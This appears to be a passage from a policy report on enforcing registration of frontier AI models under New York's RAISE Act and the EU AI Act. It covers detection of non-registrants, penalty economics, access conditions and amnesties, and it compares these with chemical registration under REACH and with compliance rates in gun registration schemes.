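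Accounts of the requests differ. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and gives their heading as "Simple request for information". On 11 October, the news site Arab48 described the requests as being about safety and reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies.

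The outcome is still unclear. In November, Virkkunen said that every company had answered the safety questions and that officials were analysing the replies, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. As of early December, there was no public count of how many of the roughly 30 companies had since published a training summary, and no announced finding that any had broken the law. Outsiders could learn part of the answer by repeating the January search.

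Developers that publish something often say little. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a public summary of training data covering 12 subjects. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted documents. OpenAI's was short and general, and Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. The UK's data protection regulator reviewed ten developers and found similar problems, including vague wording and limited information about the personal data used in training. According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), all ten have since made or promised improvements, which suggests that a regulator can get better disclosures by following up.

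Signing the EU code does not seem to make much difference to how much companies publish about their models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. The 18 from companies that had signed the code scored 27.6 on average, against 26.3 for the rest. The signatories' models scored lower on training data (45% against 51%) and on compute and energy (6% against 17%), probably because more of the other models had open weights, and developers tend to document those in more detail. The comparison covers only public documents, so the AI Office may have received much more from the signatories.

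### Chemicals registration in the EU

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, set up a registry that requires detailed filings from thousands of companies. The law took effect in June 2007 on the principle of "no data, no market". A company must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year in the EU. It must submit a dossier on the substance's identity, uses and hazards, and larger quantities require more safety tests. Companies that make the same substance normally file jointly and share the cost of testing.

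Companies got phased deadlines for existing substances only if they pre-registered them between June and December 2008. Pre-registration was free and required little information, so companies reserved a place for anything they might want to sell. ECHA had expected about 180,000 pre-registrations but received about 2.7 million, covering roughly 143,000 substances. An AI registry that offered extra time in return for a very short form could also attract many entries for models that developers never intended to keep.

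| Deadline for full registration | Existing substances covered |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more a year, and smaller amounts of some of the most hazardous substances |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes a year |

By the last deadline, about 13,600 companies had registered 21,551 substances in nearly 90,000 dossiers. The Commission had expected about 30,000 substances. Some of the difference may be due to companies that failed to register, but companies also stopped selling minor substances, and the original estimate may have been too high.

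ECHA at first relied on software to check that dossiers were complete, and issued a registration number to those that passed. In 2016 its staff began checking some parts by hand, because dossiers were passing without the information the law required. ECHA also does full compliance checks, which are much more thorough. In 2018 it carried out 286 of these and found that 211 dossiers, or 74%, lacked important safety information. ECHA concentrates on substances it is already concerned about, so this figure can't be applied to all dossiers.

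Two German agencies, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the Federal Environment Agency, checked filings more systematically, examining more than 1,800 dossiers for substances made or imported in the largest quantities. Their first report, in 2015, found that more than half of the dossiers failed at least one of the health or environmental requirements examined. For a follow-up in 2018, the agencies looked more closely at companies' reasons for omitting tests and found about a third of dossiers non-compliant, with many other cases still unresolved. Because the two reports used different methods, the lower figure does not show that the dossiers improved.

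"No data, no market" was therefore weaker in practice than it sounds, because a company with a registration number could keep selling its substance while ECHA spent years seeking the missing tests. In 2018 the Commission reported that companies had never updated about two-thirds of the dossiers. The EU later set specific deadlines for updates and raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%.

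An AI registry would have far fewer filings to check than ECHA. With a few dozen developers and perhaps 100 models, a small team could read every filing each year instead of a sample. However, ECHA's staff can compare a dossier with a legal list of required tests, many of which have standard methods. Tests of dangerous abilities in AI models are much less settled, so an official may struggle to judge whether a developer's evidence is adequate.

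Poor filings also reduce effective coverage. If developers register 45 of the 50 models that the law covers, coverage is 90%. But if a third of those entries are as deficient as the ones the German agencies found among chemical filings, the authority has adequate information on only 30 models, or 60%.

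## Finding and penalising those who do not register

Officials can question a developer about a poor filing, but if a developer never registers, they have to notice that it is missing from the registry, establish that the law required it to register, and give it a reason to do so.

From January 2027, New York's DIGIT will be able to penalise developers that fail to file, and the state's attorney general will be able to sue over breaches of the Act's other duties. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to lead her office's enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Ten days later the office was still looking for lawyers to staff it, as The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported.

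### Ways to find a missing developer

Developers that want customers are the easiest to find. An official can list the companies that have announced large models, compare the list with the register every month, and write to any that are missing. This check finds established companies that overlooked the deadline or think the law doesn't apply to them, but it misses developers that use their models only internally.

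A public release also doesn't show whether a model is above the threshold. Outside estimates of training compute help identify models far above it, but they can easily be off by a factor of two. If Epoch AI estimates that a model used 5 × 10^26 operations, DIGIT has good grounds for writing to the developer. If the estimate is 1.2 × 10^26, the true figure could easily be below 6 × 10^25. Estimates therefore tend to miss developers just over the threshold, as well as those whose models no outsider can test.

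In the EU, a scientific panel of 60 members (The Brussels Times, 2026) can alert the AI Office to unnotified models. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes these alerts as an addition to the AI Office's own monitoring. The experts may judge a model's abilities better than officials can, but they too will struggle to spot unreleased models.

The records of cloud and chip suppliers can reveal such a model, because they show who paid, how many chips they got and, for rentals, for how long. Suppose a cloud company's invoices show that a customer rented 20,000 H100s for 120 days. At full speed, these chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in that time. Real training runs often achieve less than half of that, so the customer could be on either side of New York's threshold. It might also have used the chips for many small experiments. The invoices would give an official reason to question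 the customer, but would not prove that it had to register.

Supplier records miss companies that divide their purchases among several suppliers, use smuggled chips or train abroad. New York's registration section doesn't require suppliers to report anything, and the federal reporting requirement for owners of large clusters ended in January 2025. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report some of those training large models. The proposal would not have covered developers based in the United States.

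Employees know things that suppliers and outside experts cannot see, such as whether a secret model exists and how much compute it really took. In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked people working at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. New York's published list should make such reports easier, because employees can check whether their company is on it even if they have never seen its filings.

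The Brussels Times reports that the European Commission has opened a whistleblower tool, a general complaints tool, and a separate channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. Those companies are well placed to notice when a supplier cannot produce the documents the AI Act requires. Rivals may complain too, although they have a motive to exaggerate. Complaints are least likely to expose a small, loyal team with no outside customers.

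Other regulators' files are most useful for finding companies that comply in one place but not in another. Because the EU's compute threshold is lower than New York's, the developer of a new model above 10^26 operations that is on sale in Europe should already have notified the EU. DIGIT could check its register against the EU's list of models once the Commission publishes one, though the notifications themselves may be confidential. Listed companies' accounts would help with the revenue test, but many AI start-ups are private and publish no accounts.

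Incident reports can help DIGIT find developers that should have registered. According to National Law Review (2026), every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. If a company that isn't on the register files a report, DIGIT can ask about its revenue. WRFA notes that members of the public can also report suspected incidents, which might lead officials to a developer that has filed nothing.

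A company trying to avoid registration may divide its ownership, training or operations so that no part appears to meet the legal test, or it may give false figures. New York's rule that affiliates' revenue counts together makes dividing ownership less effective. Comparing independent sources can help officials detect the other tactics, because a company has much less control over its supplier's invoices or what former employees tell officials than over what it publishes.

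### Penalties in New York

DIGIT may charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement or fails to correct false information in one. It must first give the developer notice and hold a hearing. It can also collect "an amount equal to the assessments owed", meaning the developer's share of the cost of running the Act. The total of the daily penalties has no upper limit in the text from the New York State Senate. The text does not specify whether days before the notice count, but it refers to each day the developer "fails to file", which suggests that they do.

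The attorney general can seek much larger penalties from large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An amendment cut these maximums by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lists the qualifying breaches as failing to publish or transmit a required document, making certain prohibited statements, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. Private parties cannot sue under the Act.

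It is unclear whether a missed registration could also lead to one of these larger penalties. The attorney general could argue that a disclosure statement is a document the developer must "transmit", and that the daily penalty applies "in addition to any other penalty" under the Act. The developer could reply that legislators would not have needed a specific penalty for missed registrations if the general one applied. National Law Review treats the two penalties as distinct provisions. The developer's argument seems slightly stronger, but a cautious company would allow for both penalties.

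### Penalties in the European Union

The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) applies to providers that intentionally or negligently "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation", but does not specifically mention missed notifications. A missed notification should qualify, because the duty to notify is in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models and falls directly on their providers. This is an inference from the text, and a provider could contest it in court.

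A provider would find it hard to claim that it didn't know its model would cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that developers plan training carefully and allocate the compute in advance. The claim would be more believable from a company that modified someone else's model without knowing how much compute the original took.

The Commission also has an easier way to impose a fine. It can request information from a company it suspects, as it did with more than 30 companies in August 2026 over other duties. If the company refuses to answer a formal request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, Article 101 allows a fine for that alone. The Commission would not have to prove when the company first knew that its model would exceed the threshold.

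The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with turnover of up to €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A start-up with turnover of €120 million could be fined up to 12.5% of its turnover, and a company with turnover of €9 billion could be fined up to €270 million. Actual fines could be much lower, because they must be proportionate and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company has made under a code of practice.

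*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before imposing a fine. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Suppose a provider should have notified the Commission on 15 March 2027 but did so only on 1 June 2030. The Commission would have until June 2035 if the breach continued until the provider filed, but only until March 2032 if the breach was complete when the deadline passed. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court.

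In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A missed notification alone would not normally meet this test, but it might be met if people were also using the unnotified model to carry out cyberattacks.

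### When staying out would be cheaper

New York's daily penalties add up to $365,000 over a year. That is 0.073% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, roughly the smallest that must register, and about 0.004% for one with $9 billion. A company that thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught would expect to pay $182,500 for the year.

Registration also costs money. The form is short, so suppose completing it takes $20,000 of staff and legal time. The developer must also pay its assessment, which would be $1.04 million if ten companies equally split the $10.4 million budget that Finance.ua reported. A company that stays off the register avoids both costs unless DIGIT finds it.

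Filing is cheaper than not filing when the probability of detection is greater than the cost of filing divided by the total cost after detection. That total includes a year's penalties, the unpaid assessment and the cost of filing late. It also depends on the phrase "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean that DIGIT collects only the unpaid assessment or that it also adds a penalty of the same size.

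| Assumption | Cost of filing on time | Cost if DIGIT finds the company after a year | Chance of detection above which filing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment | $20,000 | $385,000 | 5% |
| DIGIT collects the unpaid assessment | $1,060,000 | $1,425,000 | 74% |
| DIGIT collects the assessment and an equal penalty | $1,060,000 | $2,465,000 | 43% |

A company could save money by not registering, because the assessment that funds the office is almost three times as large as a year's penalties. The fine would be an adequate deterrent if companies only had to fill in the form. Few companies of this size would break the law over such a sum, but legislators could easily remove the incentive by raising the daily penalty or paying for the office from general taxation.

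Officials would almost certainly notice if a famous company such as OpenAI failed to register, and filing is cheaper for such a company in every row of the table. The penalty deters least when officials are unlikely to find the company, as with a little-known developer that uses its models internally.

The same calculation gives a very different result in the EU. For a company with turnover of €500 million, the maximum fine is about 40 times New York's annual total. Even if the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum and the chance of detection were 10%, the expected fine would be €150,000, which is probably well above the cost of preparing a notification.

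McKernon and colleagues recommend fining developers a percentage of turnover or a fixed daily sum. They prefer a percentage because a fixed fine that would ruin a small academic team would be trivial for a large AI company. They cite Pfizer's $2.3 billion penalty in 2009 (4.6% of its turnover) and Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 (about 2%). But Pfizer had promoted drugs for unapproved uses and Meta had unlawfully transferred personal data, so these cases are poor evidence that a regulator would impose such fines for failing to register. Fines on unregistered data brokers have been far smaller.

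### Why a large company may register anyway

Large companies have reasons to register that the calculation leaves out. The most important is New York's ban on operating without a current statement. The attorney general has broad civil powers outside the RAISE Act, as Mondaq notes, and New York's Executive Law allows her to ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. A developer with $9 billion in revenue that earned 5% of it in New York would lose about $1.2 million for each day it could not operate there. A court might hesitate to shut down a popular service over a missing statement, but the company could end the dispute by filing, so it would gain little by taking the risk.

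Business customers also put pressure on developers to register. They often require suppliers to promise in the contract that they comply with the law, which an unregistered developer could not honestly do. Investors ask about compliance too before putting in money. If a model caused harm, people suing the developer under other laws could point to the missing registration as a sign of carelessness, even though they could not sue over the failure to register.

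Reputation matters too, because DIGIT will publish the list. Journalists will notice if a well-known AI company is missing, and the company would struggle to explain why it had published a safety framework but not registered. These pressures are much weaker for a company with no public product, few outside customers and no plans to raise money.

### Making it unlawful to use an unregistered model

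An access condition bars third parties from buying, hosting, publishing or using anything that has not been registered. Hadfield and colleagues proposed one in 2023 that would make it unlawful for companies, individuals and governments to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers could then ask a developer for proof of registration. Medical journals apply a similar condition when they refuse to publish unregistered trials.

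Under the scheme McKernon and colleagues describe, customers would check that a model is registered by using the registry's public search page, where each model would have a unique identifier. Developers would receive a digital certificate and a logo to display. The ban on using unregistered models could begin 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, giving the public time to learn about it, and fines would depend on the scale of use and, for large organisations, on turnover. The main advantage is that customers would do much of the enforcement, so the registry would need fewer inspectors.

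They compare this to banks verifying their customers' identities, pharmacies checking that a prescription comes from a licensed doctor, and employers using the federal E-Verify system to confirm that new staff may work in the United States. E-Verify is a weaker precedent than the others because federal law does not require most private employers to use it.

In all three cases, the person checking knows that a check is necessary, but an AI customer may not, because the duty would cover only models above the threshold. A customer who finds no entry cannot easily tell whether the model is illegal or merely small. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee to large clients that a model is either registered or does not need to be. The registry could make these guarantees more reliable by also recording declarations that a model is below the threshold, with penalties for false ones.

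Suppose a country adopts an access condition for all models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Birch, the start-up from the earlier example, has published the weights of a model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations but has not registered it.

A bank wants to use Birch's model through a cloud company's online service. It asks for the registration number, finds there isn't one, and chooses another model. The cloud company could be fined too, so it tells Birch to register or be removed from the catalogue. Birch could lose a lot of sales within weeks without any official contacting it. The condition works well here because the cloud company is easy to find, has a lot to lose, and can check a model once for thousands of customers.

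The check works less well if the bank rents servers and loads Birch's weights itself. The cloud company can see that the machines are busy, but normally not which model is running. Only the bank can then check that the model is registered, and an official would have to inspect the bank to discover that it hadn't done so. The bank also needs protection if Birch registers and later lets its entry lapse. Without a grace period, the bank's fraud-detection system could become unlawful as soon as the entry lapsed.

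A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face has too many models to investigate individually, but it can rule out most of them by size. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 2.4 × 10^14 training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, according to the formula for checking reported compute (six times parameters times tokens). That is roughly 15 times the largest training dataset known in 2024. The site could therefore ask for a registration number only above a certain size, set low enough to allow for later training, which the formula leaves out.

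Birch's model would probably be large enough for the site to ask about, and the site would refuse to host it if Birch had no number. Other users might still upload compressed or modified versions under different names, and sites in other countries could keep offering the original. The condition would make the model harder to find and less respectable to use, but would not remove it from circulation.

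**A private user.** Someone who has already downloaded Birch's model can run it at home without a seller or host knowing. Few people have the equipment. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters needs about 800 gigabytes of memory at the common precision of two bytes per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer has. Compressed versions need less, and the number of people able to run them will grow as hardware improves.

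McKernon and colleagues accept that prosecuting every member of the public who uses an unregistered model would be a poor use of resources. It would also be unfair to many of them, because a private user cannot calculate the training compute or make Birch register. If Birch went out of business, the user could comply only by deleting their copy. An access condition should therefore exempt private users, or at least those who don't know that the model is unregistered, and concentrate on companies that sell or host models.

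An access condition would also not affect a model that its developer keeps in-house, because no customer would be there to ask for its registration number. The condition also needs a register of models, but New York's list covers only developers. Start-ups with little revenue can lawfully be absent from that list, so a customer could not treat a missing name as evidence of wrongdoing.

### Amnesties

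Daily penalties can discourage companies from registering once they are late. For example, a company might discover in January 2029 that it should have registered two years earlier. If DIGIT counts every day, the company would owe about $730,000 in penalties as well as its unpaid assessments. It may decide to say nothing, and the longer it waits, the more it would cost to come forward.

An amnesty gives people or companies a limited period to register late with reduced punishment or none. It is most useful for those who made an honest mistake. Among frontier developers, these might include a company that shared a training run with another firm, or one whose later training took an old model over the threshold. An amnesty is unlikely to attract a developer that has deliberately hidden a model, unless that developer has become more afraid of discovery.

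The main objection to an amnesty is that companies may put off registering if they expect another one. An amnesty is also unfair to companies that paid their assessments on time. A government can limit both problems by offering only one amnesty, announcing in advance that penalties will rise afterwards, and still collecting unpaid assessments. It can also exclude companies already under investigation and any that file false information. The best time for an amnesty is probably just before officials gain a new source of information, such as supplier records, because some companies will then expect to be found soon.

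A permanent discount on penalties for companies that come forward before officials contact them would avoid the need to choose a date. New York may not need new legislation for this. Under section 1428, DIGIT "may" levy penalties, so it could announce that it will not penalise companies that promptly correct an honest mistake. It could not make the same promise for the attorney general, and a company would want assurances from both before admitting anything.

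In the EU, the Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine, so it could lower the fine if the provider corrects the breach promptly. If a missed notification counts as a continuing breach, the five-year time limit on fines starts only when the provider files, so it would never start for a provider that stays silent.

### Registration that would reveal a crime

American law limits the government's power to punish people for failing to register when registration would expose them to prosecution. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in criminal cases. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court applied this protection to a firearms register.

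Federal prosecutors had charged Haynes with possessing an unregistered firearm. The law covered machine guns, short-barrelled shotguns and other weapons that Congress associated with criminals. Someone who had followed the law's other rules when making or acquiring such a weapon did not have to register it again. The duty to register therefore fell mainly on people who had already broken those rules. They had to give the government their name and address, describe the weapon, say where they kept it, and disclose any felony convictions.

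The Court held that this information would make prosecution much more likely, and that the risk was "real and appreciable". A proper claim of the privilege was a full defence to a charge of failing to register or of possessing an unregistered weapon (Justia). The government had suggested keeping the duty to register but restricting how officials could use the information, but the Court declined to add that restriction itself. It reached a similar conclusion the same day in *Marchetti v. United States*, about a tax that required illegal gamblers to register (Justia).

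Oddly, after the decision the government could still punish people for failing to register if they had nothing criminal to reveal, but often could not if registering would have exposed a crime. *Haynes* did not, however, legalise the weapons or prevent Congress from regulating them, and prosecutors could still bring other charges.

Congress rewrote the law later in 1968. The duty to register no longer singled out people who had broken other rules, as the Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Freed* (1971), published by FindLaw. Makers, importers and people transferring a weapon now had to register it, but recipients did not. The new law also restricted the use of registration information against the person who supplied it, according to PastPaperHero's *United States v. Freed, 401 U.S. 601 (1971)*. Congress gave people who already had unregistered weapons a 30-day amnesty. The Court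 upheld the new law in *Freed*, a case about hand grenades.

AI companies cannot use *Haynes* in the same way because corporations do not have the privilege against self-incrimination, as the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court added that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate that employee. If the director who would normally sign a registration form fears prosecution, the company can appoint someone else to sign it.

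A person who trained a frontier model without a company would have the privilege against self-incrimination but would probably still lose. In *Haynes*, the Court distinguished the firearms register from ordinary regulation, where the government asks a broad group for information that is mostly unrelated to crime. New York asks developers for their addresses, owners and contacts, and training a large model is legal. A developer might fear a fine for filing late, but that alone would not create the risk of criminal prosecution on which the decision depended.

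EU law gives companies a little more protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents from a company but cannot force it to admit an infringement. A notification under the AI Act consists of facts about a model, so this protection would rarely excuse a provider from filing.

The *Haynes* problem could become serious if a law required individual holders to register their copies of a model. Suppose Congress made it a crime to possess an open-weight model capable of helping to build biological weapons, and then ordered everyone who had a copy to register. Holders would have to report themselves for a crime, and those who refused would have a strong defence under *Haynes*. Congress could avoid this by allowing registered holders to keep their copies or by preventing prosecutors from using the filings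 against them. It could also follow its 1968 approach and place the duty on those who make and distribute the models.

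## How many gun owners registered when the law required it

Several governments have ordered private owners to register guns they already had. These laws are the closest precedents for requiring individuals to register their copies of an AI model, because people can keep either a gun or a computer file at home without telling anyone. The count of registered guns is usually official, but the number that owners should have registered is nearly always an estimate, which in the American cases often comes from a group that opposed the law.

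### State registers of assault weapons

New York, Connecticut and Illinois have banned the sale of what their laws call assault weapons, mainly semi-automatic guns with military-style features such as a pistol grip. The best known is the AR-15 rifle. All three states let existing owners keep most of these guns if they registered them.

New York's SAFE Act, which became law in January 2013, required owners of assault weapons to register them by April 2014. By the deadline, 23,847 people had registered 44,485 guns, according to WRFA's *Low Number of Residents Registered Assault Riffle Prior to Deadline*. The state police withheld these figures for more than a year and released them only after a lawsuit.

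The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, estimated that New Yorkers owned up to a million guns that needed registering, which would make coverage 4.4%. Washington Free Beacon's *New Yorkers Defy Cuomo's SAFE Act* reports that the NSSF used sales data and federal background checks. The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015) instead gives the estimate as a million owners, which would make coverage 2.4%. In Associated Press' *NY gun law critic says registration data show low compliance*, a gun-rights group attributes the million-gun figure to Governor Andrew Cuomo. An unnamed gun advocate cited in NRA-ILA's *SAFE Act under assault* (2015) put the number of guns at 2 million to 4 million, which would make coverage 1% to 2%.

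James Jacobs and Zoe Fuhr of New York University studied the law's first five years for their book *The Toughest Gun Control Law in the Nation* (2019). They too concluded that only a tiny fraction of owners had registered, according to NYU Law's *Missing the Target*. They criticised the law for defining assault weapons ambiguously and its drafters for giving too little thought to enforcement. Their conclusion is more persuasive than a lobby group's because they say they are not against gun control, but they also had no official total to compare the registrations with.

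Registration in Connecticut ran from July to 31 December 2013. The state police received 50,242 applications, according to BuzzFeed's *There Are More Than 50,000 Assault Weapons In Connecticut*.

*Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons* (Haar, 2014) reports two very different NSSF estimates of the number of guns that had to be registered. In 2011 the NSSF used national sales and manufacturing figures to estimate that Connecticut had 1.2 million rifles, of which 372,000 took high-capacity magazines and were therefore probably assault weapons under the later law. That would make coverage 14%. A more cautious estimate started from the 460,000 background checks on Connecticut residents buying rifles from dealers between 1998 and 2013. About a quarter of all rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, which implies 115,000 of them in the state and coverage of 44%.

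The larger estimate assumes that Connecticut's residents buy guns much as other Americans do. The smaller estimate leaves out private sales and all assault weapons other than AR-15s. It may also be too low because background checks rose sharply in the last three years of the period, when the AR-15 was most popular.

As in New York, some people who repeated the estimates confused the number of guns with the number of owners. *Are The Wheels Coming Off In Connecticut?*, published in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom, says that 350,000 residents owned the banned weapons. Haar had considered a figure of 350,000 unregistered guns and, assuming three or four per owner, put the number of owners at about 100,000.

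Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's ban on 10 January 2023, but the state police did not begin accepting online registrations until 1 October, which left owners three months to register. By the deadline, 29,357 people had registered 68,992 guns, according to The Center Square's *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline*.

The 1.2% in that headline is the share of all 2.4 million people with a state firearm owner's card who registered. Residents need the card to own any gun, and most cardholders probably have nothing to register, so the figure is not a coverage rate. WTTW News' *Gun Owners in Illinois Are Now Required to Register Assault Weapons* (2023) reported that the state police declined to estimate how many had something to register.

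A 2022 national poll allows a rough estimate. It found that about 20% of gun owners had an AR-15, according to NPR Illinois' *After Illinois banned assault weapons, rural gun owners registered very few* (2024). If the same share of Illinois's card holders had one, 480,000 people should have registered, and coverage was 6%. The national share could be too high for Illinois because Cook County, which includes Chicago, has had its own ban since 2013, but excluding the county raises coverage only to about 7%. Dan Eldridge of Federal Firearms Licensees of Illinois, a gun dealers' group, estimated coverage at 4% to 8% in Lincoln Daily News.

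Other guesses at how many owners failed to register were far lower. NPR Illinois' *Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered* (2024) reports that gun sellers and others thought tens of thousands had probably broken the law by missing the deadline. If 50,000 owners missed it, coverage was 37%. The poll is the better guide, since it at least asked a sample of owners what they had.

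### The federal register of braced pistols

A stabilising brace straps a heavy pistol to the shooter's forearm, but many people put the brace against the shoulder like a rifle stock. In January 2023 the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) reclassified most pistols with a brace as short-barrelled rifles, which federal law requires owners to register. Owners had until 31 May to apply to register without paying the usual $200 tax.

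The ATF had received 255,162 applications by 1 June, according to Bearing Arms' *Massive non-compliance with ATF's pistol brace rule* (2023). The agency estimated that there were 3 million to 7 million braces, while the Congressional Research Service estimated 10 million to 40 million. On these estimates, the applications covered between 0.6% and 8.5% of braces.

However, nobody had to register a gun they had altered. ATF's *Affected Parties and their Options Under the Stabilizing Brace Final Rule* listed four alternatives to registration: fitting a barrel at least 16 inches long, permanently removing the brace, handing the gun in or destroying it. Owners who threw away the brace complied without being counted. If they owned 2 million of the 3 million guns, only 1 million guns would have needed registering, and coverage would be about 26%.

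A federal appeals court blocked the rule for the plaintiffs in one case the week before the deadline, and in June 2024 a federal judge in Texas annulled it nationwide. By then some people had registered guns that they no longer needed to register. According to ATF's *Information Regarding Pending NFA Forbearance Applicants*, people with pending applications could withdraw them before 10 November 2025, after which the agency would process the rest. The agency has since proposed deleting the rule's text, and its *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached “Stabilizing Braces”* (2026) acknowledges that the rule "has rarely been in effect."

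### Canada and New Zealand

Canada set out to register every rifle and shotgun, including ordinary hunting guns. Owners could register from December 1998 and had to do so by January 2003, but those who had told the government in writing that they intended to comply got six more months. A survey for the government had estimated that there were about 7.9 million guns of all kinds. The register held roughly 6 million at the deadline, about three-quarters of that estimate.

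The Canadian government also revised its estimate of the number of gun owners before the deadline, from more than 3 million to about 2.4 million, based on new survey data. Gary Mauser, a Canadian criminologist who opposed the register, complained that the lower figure made compliance look better than it was.

Canada's Parliament abolished the long-gun register in April 2012. By then it listed about 7.1 million rifles and shotguns, and Canadians had registered about 7.8 million guns including handguns. The Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva, had estimated in 2007 that civilians owned about 10 million guns, which would make coverage 78%. This figure overstates the coverage achieved by the original campaign, because it includes guns sold after 2003, which dealers had to register at the time of sale.

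Canada paid heavily for this coverage. The government originally expected fees to pay for almost all of the firearms programme, leaving a net cost of about C$2 million. In 2002 the Auditor General reported that the programme would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005.

New Zealand opened its register in June 2023, four years after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Licence holders have until 31 August 2028 to enter all their guns, but must do so sooner if they buy or sell one or apply for a new licence. By mid-2025 the register contained several hundred thousand guns. Estimates of the country's total range from 1.2 million (the Small Arms Survey) to about 1.5 million (officials), so well under half were registered. Most owners who haven't registered their guns don't have to yet, so nobody can judge compliance until the deadline has passed.

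| Case | Window | Registered | Estimated number required | Who made the estimate, and how | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | January 2013 to April 2014 | 44,485 guns | 1 million guns, or 2–4 million | NSSF, from sales data and background checks; the higher figure from a gun advocate | 1–4% |
| Connecticut | July to December 2013 | 50,242 applications | 115,000–372,000 guns | NSSF, from background checks (low) and national sales (high) | 14–44% |
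| Illinois | October to December 2023 | 29,357 owners | About 370,000–730,000 owners | Implied by a gun dealers' group; a national poll suggests 480,000 | 4–8% |
| US braced pistols | January to May 2023 | 255,162 applications | 3–7 million, or 10–40 million | ATF; the higher range from the Congressional Research Service | 0.6–8.5% |
| Canada | December 1998 to January 2003 | About 6 million guns | 7.9 million guns | Government, from a survey | About 75% |
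| New Zealand | June 2023 to August 2028 | Several hundred thousand guns by mid-2025 | 1.2–1.5 million guns | Small Arms Survey (low) and officials (high) | Under half, deadline not reached |

### Whether a low count means defiance

Opponents of these laws usually present low registration counts as civil disobedience. In GBH's *Flouting the Law, Some New Yorkers Won't Register Guns* (2015), Tom King, president of the New York State Rifle and Pistol Association, said of the state's law that New Yorkers had "repealed it on their own."

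Some owners were defiant. Darren Bailey, a former candidate for governor of Illinois, posted a video of himself shooting at a target that read "I will NOT comply." Roger Krahl, a gun dealer, told a reporter he had registered none of his own guns. Adam Winkler, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the requirement to "asking people to register if they smoke pot." He said some will register to feel safer, while others expect never to get caught. But reporters are more likely to hear from owners who want to make a point, so these examples can't show how common defiance was.

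Owners may have moved many guns out of the state or modified them to make them legal. Haar lists owners who sold rifles outside Connecticut, returned them to dealers, gave them to the police or moved them to a second home. In Illinois, the gun dealer Robert Bevis offered to store customers' weapons while the courts considered the ban. He also suggested fitting an AR-15 with a manually operated bolt, which made the rifle legal and was easy to reverse if the ban was overturned.

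Such changes would need to be very common to explain the gap. If 15% of Connecticut's guns had left the state or become legal before the deadline, coverage would rise from 44% to 51% using the lower estimate of the number of guns, and from 14% to 16% using the higher one. In New York, coverage would reach 50% only if owners had removed or altered more than 900,000 of the supposed million guns.

Ignorance and confusion probably mattered more in Illinois. Bevis said that some owners did not know the law covered many shotguns and pistols, and complained that the state had not written to card holders. WTTW News reported that gun owners at a public hearing asked whether they needed to register springs and screws. They did not, but they did need to register pistol grips. The state police did not formally adopt the detailed rules until mid-January 2024, two weeks after the deadline.

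Illinois kept its website open, and about 6,200 more people registered that January, raising the number of registrants by 21% in a month. These late registrants were hardly defiant. Others may have wanted to register late but decided against it because they would have had to admit missing the deadline. Bevis said he would not take that risk. This is a milder form of the problem in *Haynes*, where registering would have exposed a crime.

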